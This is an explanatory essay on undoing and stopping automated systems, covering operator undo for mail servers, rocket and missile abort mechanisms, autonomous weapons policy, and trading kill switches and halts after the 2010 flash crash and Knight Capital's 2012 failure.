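Transactions protect against work that fails before it commits, but they do not help when an operator misconfigures a spam filter and the system correctly commits thousands of wrong decisions. Restoring a backup would remove the damage along with all the email that had arrived since the backup was made. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool built at the University of California, Berkeley, that repairs the damage and keeps the newer email. The paper cites estimates that operator error causes roughly 20% to 50% of system outages.

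Their tool works in three steps:

1. *Rewind* returns the whole mail server, including its operating system, to an earlier snapshot.
2. *Repair* lets the operator change anything, such as correcting the filter or replacing the mail software.
3. *Replay* repeats everything that users and incoming mail had asked the server to do since the snapshot, this time on the repaired system.

Replay requires a record of what users asked for, separate from what the faulty server did. Brown and Patterson therefore put a program between the users and the server to log each request before the server handles it. When a user deletes a message, the log records the instruction and a permanent name for the message, because the server's own message numbers could change during the repair.

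Users may already have seen emails that the repair changes or removes. The tool keeps a record, usually a short digital fingerprint, of what it showed each user and compares this with the result of the replay. If a message a user had seen is now different or missing, the tool puts a note in their mailbox explaining why. It ignores messages that appear for the first time, since those are usually a benefit of the repair.

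A user might also have deleted an email because of its contents before the repair. The tool cannot determine whether they would delete the repaired version, so it cancels the deletion and lets them decide again. This can leave unwanted mail in the mailbox, but it avoids destroying mail the user might want.

Rejected emails posed a different problem, because a sender who receives a final rejection may act on it, perhaps by telephoning instead. Brown and Patterson delayed the final rejection, typically by four hours, and immediately sent a notice that delivery had failed but that the server would keep trying. Replay delivered the email if the operator fixed the fault before the final rejection went out, but not afterwards. The delay applies Gray's principle of holding back an output, but with a time limit. Brown and Patterson did not attempt to recall email already sent across the internet.

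The tool added about half a second to the median mail-reading session in a test on a server with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of the log.

Rewinding took almost ten minutes in Brown and Patterson's system because it copied the old files forward. The storage system could restore a snapshot in about 8 seconds, but doing so destroyed all later snapshots, so the operator could not have reversed the rewind.

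Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, while users had originally sent up to 6.7. Half an hour of peak traffic therefore took about 23 minutes to replay. If a fault went unnoticed for eight hours at that load, replay would take about six hours. During replay, new email had to wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them.

These tests measured the tool's speed, not whether it helped the people running a server. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) then evaluated the tool with human participants and found that it made the email service more dependable but that some of its behaviour needed improvement.

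## Aborting missiles and other weapons

Nobody can roll back a missile launch. The only way to limit the damage is to end the flight early, somewhere the wreckage will hurt no one. Engineers first developed ways to do this for test flights, where any rocket may go off course.

### Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

A rocket range is an area of land, sea and airspace that its operators clear of people before a launch. Each rocket carries a *flight termination system*, which typically has its own battery and explosive charges. The charges usually cut open the propellant tanks, which ends the thrust and disperses the fuel before it reaches the ground. Destroying a rocket counts as safe if the debris falls inside the cleared area.

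In a *command destruct* system, safety officers on the ground make the decision and send it by radio. They watch the predicted impact point, which is where the rocket would land if its thrust ended now. Before launch they draw limit lines on a map, and they send the command if the impact point crosses one. The line has to be some distance short of the nearest town, because the impact point keeps moving until the thrust ends:

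margin = speed of impact point × stop latency

If the impact point is moving at 2 kilometres per second and the officers and equipment need 4 seconds to respond, the margin is 8 kilometres, plus an allowance for scattered debris. The calculation resembles the one for placing a light curtain in front of a press.

Command destruct fails if the radio link fails. Some flight termination systems therefore monitor a continuous signal from the ground and destroy the rocket if that signal stops. Emergency stop wiring works on the same principle. However, a faulty transmitter can cause such a system to destroy a healthy rocket. Designers can make the system wait a few seconds for the signal to return, but this also lets an out-of-control rocket keep flying for those seconds.

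An *autonomous flight safety system* needs no signal from the ground. Its onboard computer tracks the rocket's position and speed, compares them with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and triggers the charges if the rocket breaks one. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in 2017. The system avoids the delays of human decision and radio transmission, but leaves no person in the process who might notice that a limit is wrong.

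### The Starship flight of April 2023

SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on its first full test flight from Boca Chica, Texas, on 20 April 2023. According to a letter from the FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, the rocket left its expected path and the autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay".

The letter doesn't give the length of the delay, but Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put it at nearly a minute. A rocket moving at 500 metres per second would cover 25 kilometres in 50 seconds.

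The computer had detected the problem and issued the command, so the unexpected delay came between the command and its effect. That part of the stop latency is hard to measure in advance. A factory can time how long a press takes to stop, but engineers don't routinely destroy full-size rockets in flight, so they have to infer the delay from ground tests and calculations.

SpaceX investigated the accident under the FAA's supervision and listed 63 corrective actions. These included changes to the rocket to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, more design reviews, and further analysis and testing of safety-critical parts, including the flight safety system. SpaceX's licence had covered only one launch. To fly again, it had to apply for a modified licence and show the FAA that it had carried out the corrective actions. By September, SpaceX said it had upgraded the flight safety system.

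### Why nuclear missiles have no recall

The US Air Force fits its intercontinental ballistic missiles with destruct systems for test flights, but not when they stand on alert with nuclear warheads. Once an armed missile has left its silo, nobody can recall or destroy it by radio.

The main reason is that an enemy might learn to use the link. A spy could steal the codes, or enemy engineers could find a flaw in the receiver, and a single broadcast might then destroy an entire retaliatory strike. Even suspicion of such a flaw could weaken deterrence, which depends on an enemy believing that retaliation would arrive. The equipment could also go off by mistake and destroy a missile its owners meant to launch.

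The link would be useful only briefly. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, but its main engines burn for only the first few, and it releases its warheads soon afterwards. Destroying the missile after that would not stop the warheads. Aborting later would require a receiver and a charge in every warhead.

The argument for a radio link that can destroy a missile in flight is that leaders could launch by mistake. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded into US warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack, and a faulty computer chip caused further false alarms in June 1980. Officers recognised these errors before anyone launched a missile. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel argued for a way to destroy missiles after an unauthorised launch. Designers could give each missile its own secret code, so that someone who stole one code could not use it to destroy the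 other missiles.

Whether a link would make the world safer depends on how likely two events are, a mistaken nuclear launch and an enemy taking over the link in wartime, neither of which has ever happened. The link would be most useful after a technical accident or an unauthorised launch, which people might recognise within a minute or two. It would help less if a false alarm had prompted the launch and still looked real when the warheads separated. A leader who believed a launch could be cancelled might also order one sooner.

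The United States instead relies on safeguards before launch. Crews need a coded order, and no one can carry it out alone. In 1994 the United States and Russia also agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. US missiles have since been aimed at the open ocean by default, although crews can retarget them within minutes.

Nuclear bombers are easier to stop than missiles because they have crews on board and fly for hours. During the Cold War, US bombers on alert could take off on a warning and fly to a set point, where they turned back unless they received an order to attack. They would therefore also turn back if a radio failure kept the order from reaching them. Designers of missiles and drones cannot always make turning back the default, because the vehicle may have nowhere to land.

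### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that combines a radar, computers and interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

The system has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, according to a psychologist who worked on it from the 1970s and described it in a paper published by the think tank CNAS (2017). In automatic mode the computer can launch missiles unless the crew intervenes, while in semi-automatic mode the crew must order each launch. In either mode, the crew depends on the computer to classify what the radar detects.

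The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The screen therefore showed the crew on the ground a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment received no answer to its electronic identification request, and they fired in self-defence.

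The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry gives several reasons why they did not:

- The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not how to recognise a false alarm.
- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those that Iraq was known to have.
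- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning told the aircrew. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area.

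US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules were based on the assumption that hesitating was more dangerous than firing, which would have been true if a real anti-radiation missile had been attacking the crew.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would be necessary under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been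 wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, less than 1% would have been wrong.

The Patriots hit or probably hit all nine missiles. The two friendly aircraft bring the total to 11 engagements, which fits the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18% for friendly fire.

An Army briefing in July 2003 recommended operating Patriot manually rather than in automatic mode, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", batteries that work cut off from the rest of the air defence network, as the battery in Kuwait largely did.

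The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and better identification equipment. The military had already seen the existing equipment perform poorly in many exercises. However, the board expected future conflicts to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would give operators more decisions to make without giving them more time.

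The British recommendations aimed to prevent the false alarm. Every aircraft would test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning would cover every kind of failure. By May 2004 the Royal Air Force was carrying them out. These measures do not depend on a crew overruling its computer within a minute. Relying on people to intervene that quickly is also a weakness of automated cars that need drivers to take over.

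### Waving off an attack

Operators can sometimes stop a weapon after launch. A *loitering munition* is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area while its operator searches for a target through its camera. The operator of a Switchblade, a US munition that a soldier can carry in a backpack, can break off the attack during the final dive, which is called a *wave-off*. The munition then climbs away and can circle again or attack another target. Some larger guided missiles also have a data link through which an operator can change the target or divert the missile.

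An operator can wave off a munition only while it is still far enough from the target. Suppose a munition is diving at 40 metres per second. The video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The munition travels 60 metres in that time. If it then needs 40 metres to pull up, the operator cannot prevent a strike on a child who appears when the munition is less than 100 metres away. The munition covers that distance in the last 2.5 seconds of the dive.

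After a wave-off, an armed munition is still in the air with limited battery power. Some models can land and fly again. Others have to explode or crash, so the operator needs an empty place to send them.

### When the link is jammed

An enemy can block the operator's radio signals. The designer must decide in advance what the munition does then.

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
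| Continue the attack | Jamming does not protect the target | Nobody can call off the strike if a civilian appears |
| Abort by exploding or crashing at a preset place | No attack takes place without supervision | An enemy can defeat the weapon just by jamming it |
| Return to the launch area | The operator may recover the munition | It needs navigation signals, which the enemy may also jam, and brings a live warhead back to its own side |

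On a test range, aborting is the obvious choice when a weapon loses its signal, because a false alarm only wastes a rocket. In combat, an enemy can deliberately cause false alarms as often as they like. A weapon that aborts whenever it loses its signal would be useless against an enemy with good jammers, so armies have a strong incentive to build weapons that keep going without one.

The right response also depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already confirmed a target, the munition can finish the attack, although the scene may have changed since then. If it is still searching, continuing would mean choosing a target with no person involved. It could instead circle until the link returns, and abort if its battery runs low first.

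Some missiles can abort without a communications link. Near the end of its flight, Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, compares its camera image with a stored image of the target. If it cannot find a match and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a preset crash point. This protects people near a target that the missile fails to recognise, but not civilians who have entered the correct building since launch.

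In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can attack despite jamming. Some trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands, so the operator can steer the drone or wave it off until impact. Others lock on to a target the operator has picked and finish the attack on their own, but jamming can still prevent the operator from waving them off.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders set the period and area in which the weapon may attack. If it cannot complete an engagement within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

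A weapon with a jammed link cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement if it reaches its limits, but the rule lets it continue until then. The 2012 version of the directive was stricter about certain uncrewed systems. If they lost communications, it barred them from selecting and engaging any target that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text has no such provision, although it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

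Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The department's principles for AI also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive does not require that an operator be able to stop every attack. It calls autonomous weapons "operator-supervised" if they are designed so that people can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from a special review. Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Patriot would generally count as supervised, and its crew in Kuwait could have held fire. So the definition guarantees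 an opportunity to intervene, but not enough time or information to use it.

This text may no longer be in force, because the deadline for updating it has passed. President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026, and it was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 2023 version still applied in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

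### The UN talks in late 2026

No treaty specifically requires that people be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon. Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to a UN transcript of the chair's presentation.

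Reuters reported that the draft the group was discussing in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase could cover a stop control, but countries disagree on what it requires. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

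A review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. More than 100 countries wanted new law, but the conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker mandate to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026).

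The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The rule does not mention data links or specify what a commander must do when a weapon is already out of contact.

The CCW has set a deactivation standard for a much simpler weapon, the anti-personnel mine. Under a protocol that its members amended in 1996, at least 90% of the mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, for example when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An enemy cannot jam a backup that works by the battery running down, but the mine can still kill anyone who steps on it for up to four months.

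## Kill switches, trading halts and cancelled trades since 2010

Exchanges can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades that have already taken place, and trading firms can block or withdraw their own orders. These controls matter because programs place many of the orders on stock and futures exchanges without a person approving each one, so a faulty program can make thousands of trades before anyone notices. US regulators tightened the rules after 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

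### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment manager's program started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The manager wanted to *hedge* a share portfolio, which means taking a second position that gains when the first one loses. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the market for E-minis, the orders were meant to make up 9% of the volume traded.

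In the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the stock market regulator (the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) found that high-speed trading firms had bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so a program that aimed to sell 9% of that volume sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, such a program sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900.

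CME Group disputed the program's importance because the program made less than 5% of the sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. But the high-speed firms had inflated total sales by passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures industry press, puts the program's sales by 2:45 at about 35,000 contracts and those of all long-term sellers together at about 80,000, so the program made about 44% of long-term sellers' sales.

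At 2:45:28, CME's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, using a function called stop logic. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically if the price drops to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that stop logic is meant to interrupt this chain before the price moves too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

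Orders to buy had almost run out by then, and the price had fallen 1.7% in 15 seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover once trading resumed. Nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news. Buyers would then need time to work out what shares were worth, whereas in May 2010 the main problem was a temporary shortage of orders.

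The pause applied only to E-minis. The manager's program kept selling until 2:51, and many individual shares continued to fall. Trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. These pauses protected each firm but together removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with *stub quotes*, offers to buy at prices as low as one cent. Dealers had posted these only because they had to quote some price.

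Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share, did especially badly. In testimony that month, the SEC reported that more than a quarter of all ETFs had briefly lost over half their value. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. They cancelled only trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

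### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault back to 2003.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted shares to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if switched on.

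In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

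When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It kept sending out smaller orders for each customer order, even after another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer's order as filled. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, resulting in more than 4 million trades.

| | Total in 45 minutes | Average per second |
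|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $170,000 |

The positions consisted of $3.5 billion in shares that Knight had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. They accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in less than a second at the average rate. Staff were supposed to know the limit, but the monitoring tool did not display it, raised no automatic alerts and could not block orders. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but could not quickly find their source, because the account also held positions from elsewhere in the firm.

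### Why Knight's rollback made things worse

Knight's technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg, so incoming orders set off the fault there too.

Going back to the previous version of a program is a common response when something breaks just after an update. It failed here because Knight restored the old code while customers' orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg. No orders had carried that flag before 1 August, so the old code had been harmless. The fault was in the old code, but nobody had noticed it because Power Peg had not run for years. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rollback increased the share going to faulty code from one in eight to all of them.

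Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the new orders without anyone having to understand the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling staff when to do this. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, triggered when their losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router. At the average rate, the router would have reached an automatic limit of $100 million on unwanted positions in about 41 seconds. If losses were proportional to position size, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

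Even a complete stop at 10:15 would not have removed the positions Knight already held. The firm had to compensate by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold. Popper (2012), a New York Times reporter, writes that Knight put its loss from these sales at $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports the firm's later figure of $461.1 million. Knight merged with another trading firm the following year and paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

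### Controls at the firm and at the exchange

Several controls now lie between a faulty program and the market, and each one stops something different.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Orders above a set price, size or total | Wrong orders within the limits |
| Firm's kill function | Orders waiting at exchanges | Trades already made |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | Orders left behind by a lost connection | Faulty programs that stay connected |
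| Exchange kill switch | One firm's orders at one exchange | The same firm's orders elsewhere |
| Price-band halt | Trading in a share whose price moves too far | Errors that barely move the price |

**Pre-trade limits.** The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that it complied.

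Knight checked customers' orders before they entered the router, which was too early to catch the router turning 212 orders into millions. Knight also had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212. A price check also would not detect thousands of copies of a correctly priced order. Detecting those requires comparing a running total of what leaves the router with what customers asked for.

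Article 12 of the EU regulation RTS 6 requires investment firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. One such tool, described in CQG's manual *Emergency Controls*, lets an operator select orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and requires confirmation before cancelling them.

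The kill function covers only unfilled orders. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and hedges them by selling $10 million of index futures. If someone triggers the kill function when the firm has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of the futures, $6 million of the shares are left unhedged. A 2% fall in the market would then cost the firm $120,000. The operator could spare the hedging program and cancel all other orders, but only if they know which program is at fault, which Knight's staff did not find out in time.

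Many exchanges have a **cancel-on-disconnect** control, which cancels a firm's waiting orders if its connection fails. The firm's computer sends a regular signal, and the exchange does this when the signal stops, much as an emergency stop circuit cuts the power when a wire breaks. Without this control, old orders could remain on the exchange while prices moved, and the firm could not withdraw them. But a brief network fault can also cause the exchange to cancel orders that were hedging a position. The control would not have helped Knight, because its router was still connected and sending orders.

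**Exchange kill switches.** After Knight's failure, US exchanges introduced switches that block a firm's orders when its trading passes a set limit. These work even if the firm's own software is broken or its staff are still looking for the cause. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (reproduced in the UK's FCA Handbook) requires exchanges to cancel a firm's waiting orders in certain cases, including when the firm asks because it cannot delete them itself and when duplicate orders were entered by mistake.

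An exchange can monitor only the trades on its own system. A firm with a $50 million limit on each of ten exchanges could build up nearly $500 million in unwanted positions without reaching any of the limits. If a firm buys shares on one exchange and hedges them on another, the first may cut it off for what looks like a dangerous position, even though the firm is taking little risk overall.

Since 2013, US exchanges have prevented a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% in either direction for most large companies' shares, though it can be wider at some times of day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the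 market closes for the day.

A halt protects other traders from extreme prices but does not identify who is causing them. A program can also lose money without moving prices far enough to trigger a halt. Only about 40 of the roughly 150 stocks affected by Knight's trading moved by more than 10%, according to the news report *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012).

### Halts that did harm

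On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after heavy falls in China. The price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, most of them ETFs. One consumer goods fund fell 32%, while the shares it held fell only about 9%.

Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it contains. That morning, many of those shares had not started trading or were halted, so traders could neither calculate the fund's value reliably nor hedge a purchase. Many stopped buying, and sell orders then pushed the fund's price down until it halted as well. Some funds rebounded so fast after a halt that they hit the upper edge of the price band and halted again, which delayed the return to a normal price.

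Investors' large numbers of orders to sell at any price also contributed, as did slow openings at the NYSE, which left traders short of information. The halts made both problems worse by removing the prices that traders needed. Exchanges later changed how a halted share or fund reopens. If buy and sell orders don't balance within a set price range, the exchange extends the halt and widens the range, so that the first price after the halt is less likely to be extreme.

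On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits that day, reaching the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% roughly two minutes after the pause ended. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night, after four days.

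Critics blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day and the market is down 6%. If it waits and others push the market down to 7%, the fund cannot sell until tomorrow. Selling now is safer for the fund, but brings the halt closer. The Chinese design made this especially likely because its two levels were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 points between the first two levels in the US.

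The speed of the second fall on both days fits this explanation. However, investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Removing the circuit breaker did not end the decline either. The Shanghai Composite, another Chinese index, fell more than 5% on 11 January and almost 23% over the month.

Studies of other markets also disagree. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) examined shares on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which could not rise or fall more than 7% in a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which fits poorly with the claim that fear of being trapped drives selling. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found no such effect in Japanese stock index futures, although traders there could switch to a similar contract in Singapore.

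Falls of 7% in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide halts on four days in March 2020. The index never reached the next threshold, 13%, so traders did not race to the next halt as they had in China. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared at the SEC's request, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and four halts are a small sample. The most defensible reading is that a halt can attract selling when the threshold for a longer one is close, but does not always do so.

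### Cancelling trades as a form of rollback

"Clearly erroneous" rules allow exchanges to cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. This is a kind of rollback, but it reverses only those trades, not everything people did because of them.

Suppose a share was worth $40 just before the flash crash. A trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and quickly resold them at $25, for a profit of $10,000. The purchase was 62.5% below the earlier price, so the exchange cancelled it. The sale was only 37.5% below, so it stood. The trader now owed 1,000 shares and had to buy them at $40, which turned the profit into a loss of $15,000.

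Databases avoid this problem with locks, but a stock market cannot lock a share for hours while officials decide whether its last trade was valid. Cancelling all the later trades would also disrupt people who had nothing to do with the mistake.

The 60% threshold was also set after the event, so traders who considered buying during the crash could not know which purchases would stand. This gave them a reason to stay out when buyers were most needed. CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance, and the SEC approved new rules that September. If an event involved 20 or more stocks, exchanges would generally cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For fewer than five stocks, the threshold was 3% to 10%, depending on the share price.

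The rules therefore made it harder to cancel trades after a large failure than after a small one. A large failure involves more people who have already acted on their trades. A low threshold could also cancel genuine trades on a day when the whole market was moving.

Knight's failure affected about 150 stocks, so the 30% threshold for cancelling trades applied. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of those stocks. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. If it opened at $3.50, a sale to Knight at $14 would be cancelled, but one at $4.50 would stand because it was less than 30% above the opening price.

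Knight wanted more trades cancelled, but the SEC kept to the rules, according to *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), a post by the campaign group Better Markets that cites the Wall Street Journal. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that clear rules had given the market certainty, according to *SEC* (2012), a note by the law firm CMS.

When an erroneous trade stands, the firm that made the error bears the loss, so it has a reason to install better controls. Cancelling the trade moves some of that loss to the other side, including people who have already resold or hedged. But letting the trade stand can also harm a broker's customers and trading partners if the loss is large enough to bankrupt the broker. Better Markets cites experts who thought that Knight's capital loss worried regulators more than the flash crash had.

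### Citigroup's unfinished basket, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed that value into the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million over the incident in 2024.

| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
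| Blocked by controls | $255 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of the basket but allowed the rest through. Database transactions prevent this kind of partial action. The bank sold 24 times as much as the trader intended. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, and Sweden's main index dropped about 8% at one point.

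The software had shown a warning with 711 lines of alerts, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading them. Citigroup's monitoring staff were also slow to pass on the alerts they received. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it.

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. The bank still lost $48 million, because cancelling the order did not reverse the sales already made.

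### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many had placed them at the last internal gateway so an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm. Knight's router had no check at this point.

In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA also reported that some firms' simulations did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and that some firms had not recorded who was in charge of the controls. At certain firms, the compliance staff responsible for challenging traders had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two firms. It relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and it published no results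 on how quickly any firm could stop trading.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, responded to the price falls of May 2022 by organising a wider review in 2024. It found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes *hard blocks*, which a trader must not be able to override, from *soft blocks*, which warn the trader and can be dismissed. Every firm that trades by algorithm must have hard blocks. ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block require some effort, such as entering the order again, which would make it harder for a trader to click past 711 warnings, as one did in May 2022.

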